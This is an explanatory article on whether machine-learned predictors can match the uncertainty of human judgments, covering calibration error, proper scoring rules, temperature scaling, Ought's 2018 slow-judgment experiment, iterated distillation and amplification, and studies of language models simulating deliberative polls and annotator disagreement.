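# Calibrated prediction of human judgments: whether machine-learned predictors can match the uncertainty of the humans they imitate

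## What it means to predict a judgment with calibrated confidence

A judgment predictor is a machine-learning model trained to predict how people answer questions. People give some answers within seconds (fast judgments) and reach others only after thought, research or discussion (considered judgments). Considered judgments take a lot of work, so a model that could predict them would save much of it. No such model will always predict correctly, and its users need to be able to tell when a prediction is uncertain. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives are right on average. Among all the predictions it makes with probability 0.8, for example, 80 percent match the person's answer. Most of the tools for checking calibration come from weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers adopted them later.

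Suppose Alice reads a claim by the politician Rob Portman that Ohio lost over 100,000 more jobs after the stimulus package passed. She can guess in half a minute whether this is true, but she would have a better answer after an hour with the employment statistics. The task is to predict that better answer without making her spend the hour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, set up a small version of this task with real political statements, including Portman's. Volunteers gave a probability that a statement was true, first within 30 seconds and again after some minutes of online research (the "slow" judgment), and the models had to predict the slow judgment. A fast model that learns to reproduce a slower process of human or human-guided reasoning is also known as a distiller, from "distillation", the name for such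 training on the *Predicting Slow Judgments* page of Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Evans.

### Three uncertainties behind one number

Suppose the predictor outputs 0.5 for Alice and the Portman claim. This number could describe at least three things, which are easy to confuse because all of them are loosely "uncertainty about whether the claim is true."

A predictor's output could be the probability that Alice herself will report. She has looked at the figures, which support either answer depending on the starting month, and she reports 0.5. That number expresses her uncertainty about jobs in Ohio. A predictor that outputs 0.5 in this case may be certain that she will report 0.5.

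A 50% prediction that a person would call a claim true could describe the spread of answers across people. Half of a population would call the claim true and half would call it false, and every one of them might be certain. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They assume that, for a given question, each person draws an answer independently from the same set of probabilities, called the human answer distribution, and they estimate it by the share of votes each answer receives. A single person could have such a distribution too, since Alice might answer differently if asked afresh every few months, but votes from a hundred different people do not measure that.

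The 0.5 could instead express the predictor's own uncertainty about what Alice will say. Perhaps she will have a firm opinion after her hour, but the model can't predict which one.

A small calculation shows how much gets lost when one number has to serve for all of these. Let one predictor put all its probability on Alice reporting 0.5, and let another put half its probability on her reporting 0.1 and half on 0.9. The average forecast of the split predictor is

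0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5,

the same as that of the predictor that is sure. Evans and colleagues scored their models by the squared difference between the predicted and the reported probability, and under that score the best single number to output is the average. So both predictors output 0.5. If each is right about Alice, the sure one has an error of zero and the split one has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 every time, and nothing in the output warns the user of this. The difference matters in practice. Paying Alice for her hour is a waste in one case, because she will only write down 0.5, while in the other her answer would settle almost everything that the predictor left open.

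The split case is probably closer to real data. In the 2018 experiment, a model that always answered 0.5 had a mean squared error of 0.137 on the political statements. People's later judgments were therefore roughly 0.37 (the square root of 0.137) away from the midpoint, so most of these people leaned one way or the other.

In the blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, Jessica Hullman distinguishes predictions that name one answer, those that give each answer a probability, and those that give a distribution over what those probabilities might be. Drawing on work by Viktor Bengs and co-authors, she explains that no loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) can reward a model for faithfully reporting a distribution over probabilities, because checking it would require observing an event's "true probability," and we only observe whether the event happened.

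This difficulty mostly doesn't affect predictions of Alice's judgments, because when she reports a probability, she types a number into a form, and we can observe that number. A forecast that spreads its weight over 0.1 and 0.9 can be graded against what she types. The difficulty returns when the target is the share of a population that would answer "true" and each question has only one person's answer. With several independent answers per question, one can estimate the share, as a researcher points out in the comments under Hullman's post.

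### Calibration and how to measure it

For the next few steps it helps to let Alice answer just "true" or "false". The standard definition of perfect calibration in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Here Ŷ is the answer the model predicts, P̂ is the probability it assigns to that answer, and Y is the answer that counts as correct. Guo and colleagues worked mostly with image labels, so for them Y was what the picture showed. The formula does not specify what Y stands for, and in Alice's case Y is her verdict.

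Calibration is useful, according to Hullman, because someone who chooses an action based only on the forecast can't do better than to treat calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. This guarantee doesn't cover what the same person could have done with a better forecast.

One cannot check the definition directly, since a model may never output exactly the same probability twice. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into M groups by their probability and compare, in each group, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

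ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the m-th group, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in it, and n is the total number of predictions. For each group, acc is the share of predictions that came out right, and conf is the average stated probability. The table shows the calculation for ten invented forecasts of whether Alice will call a statement true. The predictor used only three different probabilities, so each probability forms its own group. A forecast "came out right" if Alice said "true".

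| Stated probability of "true" | Forecasts | Alice's verdicts | Share "true" | Gap | Gap × share of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 true, 3 false | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 true, 1 false | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 true, 1 false | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| All | 10 | 5 true, 5 false | | | ECE = 0.12 |

This predictor is overconfident: its probabilities lie too close to 0 and 1. (Guo and colleagues follow only the answer with the highest probability, so that a 0.1 for "true" counts as a 0.9 for "false". Here this gives eight predictions at 0.9 with six of them right, and again an ECE of 0.12.)

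A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed share on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration lies along the diagonal. The ten forecasts above would give a line that crosses the middle of the diagonal but is flatter than the diagonal. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, printed such a comparison as a table for 85 rain forecasts by the US Weather Bureau and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show how many predictions fall in each group, so a large departure from the diagonal may rest on a handful of cases.

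Ten forecasts are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Even if "0.9" were exactly right, the chance of at least one miss in four forecasts would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Published ECE values are usually computed from thousands of predictions, and even then they depend somewhat on where one draws the boundaries between groups.

### Why calibration is not enough

Alice called five of the ten statements true. If a predictor answers 0.5 for every statement, all its forecasts fall in one group, the share of "true" in that group is 0.5, and its ECE is zero. It scores better on ECE than the predictor in the table, even though it gives plausible and ridiculous claims the same forecast.

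The trick works for any base rate (the overall share of cases in which the event happens). Meteorologists call it the climatological forecast: they give the long-run frequency of rain on a date, regardless of current conditions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) illustrate this with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster, who knows μ, gives exactly that second distribution. A climatological forecaster, who doesn't know μ, gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 in every round, which is the overall distribution of outcomes.

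The usual test of calibration for such forecasts measures how much of each forecast's probability lay below the outcome, and checks that these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters passed, and so did a third, taken from an earlier paper by Hamill. Each of the third forecaster's forecasts was deliberately made too high, too low or too wide, in proportions that made the errors almost exactly cancel. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated over a whole collection of questions while being wrong about each one, if the errors average out. A judgment predictor that is too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones could appear well calibrated for the same reason.

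The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, which Gneiting and colleagues define as the concentration of the forecasts. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, one can think of sharpness as how far the forecasts are from the base rate. Sharpness alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can always forecast 0 or 1. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

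### Scores that reward honesty

Ideally, a single score would reflect both properties, and a forecaster couldn't improve it by reporting something other than what she believes. Brier's paper starts from the second requirement. Forecasters at the Weather Bureau faced scoring systems that made it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather.

His remedy, now known as the Brier score, is the squared error of the probability. If the forecast is p and the outcome y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q but states p. Her expected score is

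q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster's stated probability p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected score only by forecasting honestly. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25 and a forecast of 1 has 0.30.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. It is easy to invent rules that fail this test, such as one that uses the plain distance |p − y| instead of the square. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while claiming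 certainty has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery make the same criticism of the linear score, which rewards a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. That score looks reasonable, but it encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

Counting correct answers is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because a prediction of "true" with probability 0.51 gets the same score as one with probability 0.99. A model can therefore be very accurate even if its probabilities are useless.

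The other strictly proper rule in common use is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Neural classifiers usually train on it, under the name cross-entropy. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecast assigns a probability of 0.01 to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and its log loss is 4.6. Log loss has no maximum, and it is infinite when a forecast assigns zero probability to an event that occurs.

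Return to the ten forecasts in the table. Their average Brier score is 0.218, and always saying 0.5 would score 0.25, so the ranking that ECE gave is now reversed. One can split the 0.218 into parts:

0.250 − 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.218.

The 0.250 is the score of the base-rate forecast. The 0.050 is what the predictor gains by sorting the statements into groups that Alice really does treat differently, and the 0.018 is what it loses by overconfidence within those groups. An overconfident predictor that knows something can be worth more than a calibrated one that knows nothing. Brier's own example has the same shape. Rain fell on three of ten occasions, the actual forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. (He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice what the formula above gives.)

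Comparisons of this kind are reliable only on the same set of questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a better score on a different set may only mean that the set was easier to predict.

Proper scores also resolve the puzzle about the two predictors of Alice's reported probability. The squared error of a forecast distribution's average is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the same average gets the same score. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss at length, can distinguish between such distributions. In its lower-is-better form, it is the average distance between the forecast's possible values and the actual report, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. If Alice reports 0.9, the predictor that put all its probability on 0.5 scores 0.4, and the one that split its probability equally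 between 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If she reports 0.5, the first scores 0 and the second again scores 0.2. We can therefore train and test a model on its uncertainty about Alice's report, provided that it outputs a distribution over her answers instead of an average.

### Correcting overconfidence with one number

When a model is overconfident across the board, the commonest repair is temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw score z for each possible answer, and one divides all the scores by a single number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

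probability of answer k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on data held back from training. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model's top answer does too. With two answers, setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 0.9 (odds of nine to one) becomes 0.75 (three to one) and 0.1 becomes 0.25. This calibrates the forecasts in the table, reducing their ECE to zero and their Brier score to 0.20. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that the fitted T for neural classifiers is typically above 1, which flattens the probabilities.

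### What the confidence should match

All of this assumes that what counts as the correct answer Y is settled. For a judgment predictor, it is disputed, and there are three serious candidates.

A predictor's confidence of 0.8 could mean three different things. If it matches a considered judgment, Alice (or whoever the model imitates) would call 80 percent of the statements with that forecast true after her hour of research. If it matches the human answer distribution, 80 percent of a stated population would call this particular statement true. If it matches the truth, 80 percent of the statements with that forecast are true, regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

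The same output can be excellent on one of these readings and terrible on another. If 60 percent of adults would call the Portman claim true, Alice would decide after her research that it is false, and complete records would show it to be true, then the ideal forecasts for "true" are 0.6 for the population, 0 for Alice and 1 for the fact. Using the majority vote as the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. A predictor that outputs 0.6 for each of a hundred statements that 60 percent of people call true describes the population perfectly. Measured against the majority label, it is right every time with a confidence of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4, and a standard correction would push it towards certainty. Baan and colleagues identify this defect in the usual way of measuring calibration.

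The candidates are also sometimes hard to separate. For the political statements in the 2018 experiment, the "truth" was the verdict of professional fact-checkers, and Evans and colleagues remark that one could model this verdict as an especially slow judgment by an expert.

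## The case for predicting considered judgments and admitting ignorance

The best-known argument for predicting considered judgments comes from the project behind the 2018 experiment, which Owain Evans of Oxford and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought carried out with five colleagues. They thought that considered judgments are the ones people most need automated, and that they cost too much to collect in bulk. They also expected models to fail to predict many of them, so a model should be confident only where it has learned a pattern.

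### Why aim at the slow answer

Many useful judgments take time. Evans and colleagues mention a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper she has read carefully. A model trained on quick reactions learns to predict those reactions instead. Suppose a student gets video lectures recommended by a system that learns from clicks and likes. The system will probably learn to avoid lectures that are inaudible or off-topic, but it won't learn to avoid a lecture that seems useful and is full of errors, because viewers only find the errors if they track down the lecturer's sources. The student would rather have the opinion of someone who had checked those sources.

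This matters more when a system optimizes for the quick signal. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides about the project, Evans imagines an AI agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after five days of thought. An agent that maximizes clicks or ad revenue might also do well by that standard for a while, since quick signals correlate with considered approval, but he expects the two to diverge eventually. The project's interest in AI safety starts with this problem. An AI system meant to decide as a human would should imitate humans who have had time to think. Evans adds that training on slow judgments has to be competitive with training on quick signals, both in speed and in the amount of data. Otherwise, presumably, developers will keep using the quick signals.

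Evans favors training the model to predict considered judgments rather than the truth because he ultimately cares about judgments that depend on preferences, which aren't true or false. For example, no fact-checker can establish whether a lecture will help Alice with her thesis. Even for political statements, the fact-checkers whose verdicts are treated as the truth are sometimes wrong.

### Quick guesses as cheap evidence

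If it takes five hours to find the errors in one lecture, a million such evaluations take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. Evans and colleagues proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many more fast ones. Alice's guess after half a minute is some evidence about what she will conclude after an hour, and so are other people's guesses. Film recommenders already use a similar method, called collaborative filtering, to predict a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar taste.

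Evans illustrates the idea with invented answers from Alice. Each number is the probability she gives that the statement is true.

| Statement | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | After long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut the Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
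| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice rejects the claim about Sharia law at once and never changes her mind, so her 20-second answer would have been enough. She starts at 50% on each of the other three statements and ends up at 0%, 100% and 20%. A model that has seen only her 20-second answers has no basis for a confident forecast about these three. It can still put nearly all its probability on 0% for the Sharia claim and spread its forecast widely for the others. Then Alice can skip researching Sharia law and spend her time on Rubio's votes.

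Fast answers can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier research in which people stuck more closely to a rule's wording when they had to wait before judging whether someone had broken it. The suggested explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. A model could not learn of a bias like this from quick answers alone, but it could learn to correct for it if some people gave both quick and slow answers.

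### Knowing what it knows

The project's tasks are plausibly "AI-complete", meaning roughly that solving them in full generality would take an AI with the whole range of human abilities. Evans and his colleagues therefore didn't expect the models of 2018 to predict very accurately. They wanted algorithms that "know what they know": confident and accurate where they have found a pattern, and uncertain, with calibrated probabilities, where they haven't.

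Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model does this. Evans and colleagues point out that a system can do reasonably well on most cases and still make large errors on the demanding ones, including cases chosen to fool it. Ought wanted calibration to hold under distribution shift, when the questions differ from those in training. On this view, a trustworthy system can't always find the best action in a new situation, but it should recognize that the situation is new and act conservatively. It might ask a person for guidance or take an action known to be safe everywhere.

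All this assumes that recognizing a hard question is easier than answering it. That is plausible in many cases, since a model doesn't need Ohio's employment figures to detect that statements about state employment are rare in its training data. It is less obvious for questions that look familiar but have unexpected answers, which are the ones an adversary would pick. The 2018 report itself calls predicting whether a question is challenging for humans "an intrinsically difficult task".

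### Iterated distillation and amplification

Ought's interest in slow judgments was part of a larger plan, iterated distillation and amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to demonstrate or evaluate. The guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* summarizes Christiano's scheme and expresses the hope that an AI whose learned parts were all trained this way would stay aligned with its user's interests and still perform as well as any other AI.

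Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explain the method with a toy example in which a model that can already add learns to multiply large numbers:

1. The model learns the easiest problems from correct answers, such as 9 × 8 or 10 × 234.
2. It learns from demonstrations how to split a problem into easier ones and combine the results. For example, 84 × 19 is 80 × 19 plus 4 × 19.
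3. In the amplification step, the model solves somewhat harder problems by splitting them and answering the parts.
4. In the distillation step, the model trains on the answers it has just produced, until it can give them directly without splitting anything.
5. The last two steps repeat with harder problems.

Once the model can answer 84 × 19 and 300 × 19 directly, it can solve 384 × 19 with a single split: 1,596 + 5,700 = 7,296. It then learns to give that answer directly too. Without distillation, it would have to split every problem down to single digits, and the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

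A human expert would split questions about economic policy into smaller ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a version in which an expert puts subquestions to the current model and composes an answer from its replies. A second model learns to imitate the expert's part, which saves the expert work, and the main model trains on the resulting answers. In tests on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, this method was at worst modestly slower than training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split problems, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-written program played the expert in all five tasks, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split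 up interesting real questions.

Overconfidence becomes dangerous in the distillation step, because the model's answers to easy questions become its training data for harder ones. Suppose each question splits into two easier ones, and the combined answer is right only if both parts are. If the model gets 95 percent of the easiest questions right, makes independent errors, and learns its training answers perfectly, it will get 90 percent right at the next level (0.95²), then 81, 66 and 44 percent at the levels after that. Real distillation would add errors of its own, which tend to be larger on questions unlike the training data. In their 2019 proposal, Evans and colleagues expect these errors to cause trouble both during training and afterwards. If the fast model is calibrated, though, the system can notice when a quick answer is likely to be wrong and split the question instead, whereas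 an overconfident model would pass the mistake on to the next round.

Calibration gives only partial protection here, because the fast model's confidence is about what the slow process would answer. If the expert splits a question badly, the slow process gives a wrong answer, and even a perfectly calibrated fast model may predict it with near certainty. The model's uncertainty can show where distillation failed, but not where the model faithfully copied an error.

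### The 2018 experiment

The project tested the simplest part of this plan, predicting ordinary people's slow judgments, on two kinds of question. In the Fermi comparisons, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's back-of-the-envelope estimates, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. They could calculate but not look anything up. In the other task, people judged political statements like Portman's, taken from the fact-checking site Politifact, and could research them online.

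In a pilot study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accuracy on the Fermi comparisons rose from 59 percent for the quickest judgments to 79 percent for the slowest. On Politifact, where the slowest judgments came after up to nine minutes, accuracy rose from 56 to 65 percent. But people also became much more confident. Evans reports that their squared error, which penalizes unjustified confidence, tended to fall on the Fermi comparisons and rise on Politifact. So a few minutes of research made people overconfident about political claims, even though they were right more often, and a predictor that matches considered judgments will reproduce this overconfidence.

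Paid workers were also hard to motivate. Evans and colleagues couldn't find a payment scheme that stopped people from answering 50% to everything without also tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. For the main study, they used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to improve their probabilistic judgments. The volunteers used a web app called ThinkAgain, where Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration in return.

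Each volunteer entered a probability for a question three times. For a Fermi comparison, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it (the medium judgment), and another 180 seconds for the slow judgment. For Politifact, the corresponding periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could stop early, so the "slow" judgment on an easy question might have taken less than 30 seconds. Those who used all the time had about four minutes for a Fermi comparison and eight for a political statement, far less than the hours or days in the examples that motivated the project.

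The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions. The Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. A third of the judgments were slow, or about 2.6 per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement. In each task, at least half of the people answered five questions or fewer.

The researchers held back some of the slow judgments for testing. To simulate a scarcity of slow judgments, they also hid many of the others from the training data. Under "light" masking, 10 percent of the pairs of a person and a question kept their slow judgment, and under "heavy" masking 3 percent did. For every judgment in the test set, they also removed the same person's medium judgment on the same question and, with 80 percent probability, the fast one. This keeps the test from being too easy, but it also means that the models usually had to predict a person's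 slow judgment without that person's fast one, using the person's answers to other questions and other people's answers to the same question.

Two of the algorithms were standard collaborative filtering methods. The nearest-neighbor method predicts from the most similar cases in the data, and singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each person and each question by a few learned numbers and combines them to predict the answer. Both treated Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes as two different people. A neural version of collaborative filtering predicted her whole sequence of answers at once, and a variant made the predicted answers change linearly over time. Hierarchical Bayesian regression pooled everyone's answers to a question, ignored who had given them, and fitted their trend over time.

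Two further "clairvoyant" predictors had access to the correct answer. One predicted that every person would give the correct answer with full confidence, and the other predicted people's average response to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied. The table shows each method's mean squared error on the test set, where lower is better.

| Method | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy |
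|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Neural, straight line | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Neural | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Clairvoyant, fully confident | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
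| Clairvoyant, average response | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

Without masking, hierarchical regression had 29% less error than a constant 50% forecast on the Fermi comparisons, but only 10% less on Politifact. The neural methods barely improved on the constant forecast for the Fermi comparisons, and the straight-line variant did worse than the constant forecast under masking.

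The masking results are more encouraging for the idea of replacing most slow judgments with fast ones. With only 3 percent of the slow judgments left, the best method kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over the 50% forecast on both tasks. But fast and slow judgments were very similar in this dataset, so fast ones should be good substitutes. The method would probably lose more of its advantage on a task where an hour of research often changes Alice's mind.

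### Why knowing the truth made the forecast worse

It may seem strange that a predictor with access to all the right answers did much worse than one that always says 50%. The reason is that the people didn't know the right answers. Let s be the probability that a person gives to the correct answer. The fully confident clairvoyant has a squared error of (1 − s)², and the constant forecast has (s − 0.5)². The difference is

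(1 − s)² − (s − 0.5)² = 0.75 − s,

so the clairvoyant does better only if the person gives more than 75 percent to the correct answer. On Politifact the average difference was 0.242 − 0.137 = 0.105, which implies that people gave the correct answer a probability of 0.645 on average. For the Fermi comparisons the same calculation gives 0.672.

The squared distance between the truth and a person's judgment is the same whichever we treat as the forecast, so the clairvoyant's error of 0.242 on Politifact is also the squared error of the volunteers' slow judgments. Someone who admitted ignorance by answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. By this measure, the volunteers did only slightly better, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine.

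The clairvoyant that predicted the average response did much better, because it allowed for people's doubts and mistakes. On Politifact it beat every other method, and Evans and colleagues concluded that a strong language model that could work out the truth would help predict people's judgments. But on the Fermi comparisons, hierarchical regression did better with no masking (0.098 against 0.111). Other people's answers to the same question were more informative there than the correct answer. This supports treating human judgment as a separate target, at least for questions that many people get wrong.

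### What was wrong with the data

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset "is unlikely to be a good testing ground" for predicting slow judgments, and they give several reasons.

Fast and slow judgments were too similar for the slow ones to add much. A better task would need more thought, and every bit of extra work would improve the answer a little, because otherwise people won't bother to continue.

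Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. When the researchers ranked participants by their performance on one half of the Fermi data and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two thirds were all equally good. Collaborative filtering depends on such differences, so the difficulty of detecting them partly explains why the neural methods failed. The answers also carried little information. Although participants could choose from 20 probabilities, they mostly gave 95 to 100% on easy questions and 50 to 55% on hard ones, and rarely leaned confidently towards the wrong answer.

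Finally, the models couldn't make use of the questions' content. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the researchers tried overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of a general pattern. The most successful method, hierarchical regression, didn't use the text of the questions. It therefore has no information about a statement that nobody has judged yet, which is where a judgment predictor would be most useful.

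The most serious gap in the argument about admitting ignorance is that Evans and colleagues aimed for calibrated predictions but scored only squared error, and reported no calibration score for any model. Ought's description of the public code covers the datasets, the models and a question generator, and doesn't mention a calibration measure either. A squared error of 0.123 could come from a model that is moderately wrong on every question or from one that is nearly perfect on half of them and very wrong on the rest, and the case for deferring to a person depends on which it is. The Bayesian regression could in principle have produced a full distribution over each person's answer, and someone could still score such a distribution using the published data. The experiment also didn't test the models under distribution shift, since the researchers drew the test set at random and the same people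 and questions could appear in both training and testing.

The report suggests collecting millions of mostly fast judgments, or using tasks without an objective answer. (The team had tried to get researchers to rate how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteered.) The report also suggests recording the steps people take while they deliberate, which would be expensive. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study that simulates the judgments of individual evaluators, 21 people judged 100 items in each of two datasets. Each judgment took just under a minute on average, and explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took about five more minutes.

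### Later attempts with language models

Modern language models remove one of the obstacles of 2018, because they can process the text of a question and draw on a lot of information about its subject. The closest recent studies test whether these models can predict how people's opinions change after deliberation. Most use deliberative polls, in which a representative group answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issues, and then answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider a question properly. Average opinions often shift substantially, so these polls may avoid the problem of fast and slow judgments being nearly the same.

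Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 registered voters. They gave five language models the participants' demographic profiles and had them answer the questions in character, with and without the briefing material. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile by 0.50 points. Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the participants' answers, and DeepSeek V3's answers barely changed.

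In a further test, the researchers replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on irrelevant subjects such as pasta and chess. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's answers still became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the human change. A shift in the right direction is therefore not necessarily a response to the arguments. The comparison with people is a bit unfair to the models, because the participants also talked to each other while the models only read. Wali and Tayyab also didn't show the models a first answer before asking for the second, so they didn't test whether a person's initial view helps to predict her later one.

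Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had similar results with newer models, including GPT-6-sol. They built 498 agents from the survey records of respondents to a South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way these changed. In separate simulated debates on other policy questions, between 35 and 50 percent of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides over three rounds. But in five of the six models, the agents' average final position was nearly the same when they could see only their own earlier contributions. Reminding an agent of its starting position made it much less likely to move. This could be a problem for giving a language model Alice's quick guess as evidence, because the model might stick to the guess.

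The models that failed in these studies were given a description of a person and had to answer as that person. Unlike the 2018 project, neither study trained a model on pairs of earlier and later answers, so they don't show whether such training would work with a modern language model. America in One Room could now supply up to 37,872 pairs for it (526 people times 72 questions), about four times as many as the ThinkAgain volunteers produced, although they would cover only 72 different questions.

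## The case for reproducing the spread of human answers

If a hundred people each spent an hour on the Portman claim, they probably wouldn't all reach Alice's conclusion. Machine-learning datasets usually leave out this kind of disagreement. Several people (the annotators) label each item, the majority answer becomes the "correct" one, and the other votes are discarded. Barbara Plank, Joris Baan, Lora Aroyo and others think the other votes are informative, and that a good predictor of human judgments should reproduce the full distribution of human answers.

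Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to mistakes such as slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all be right. She thinks majority voting makes sense for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but less sense for whether a comment is toxic, since two people can read the comment carefully, answer differently and both have a point.

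Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) state the view more strongly in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of answers is the correct thing to learn, not a noisy measurement of one true label. They also report that models trained this way match human answers better without losing accuracy. Their claim covers only legitimate disagreement, though, and vote counts alone don't show which disagreements are legitimate.

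### Why people give different answers

Some questions are ambiguous. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives an example in which a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough, and mentions that about forty thousand people once squeezed into it. Three of five annotators said it follows that the place doesn't hold many people, and the other two said the text contradicts this. They may have disagreed because forty thousand is a lot of people, but perhaps not for a stadium.

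People also differ in their values and knowledge. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two imagined annotators judging whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One always says yes and the other always says no, because they have different thresholds for offense. In another example, one annotator knows that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and the other wrongly thinks it can't. Both pairs would disagree again if asked later, but only the second pair disagrees about a fact they could look up.

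Annotators are also sometimes careless. One text in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. One annotator concluded from this that preprints could cost as much as $5, and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four annotators in the study, including the one who had written this explanation, later reviewed it and rejected it.

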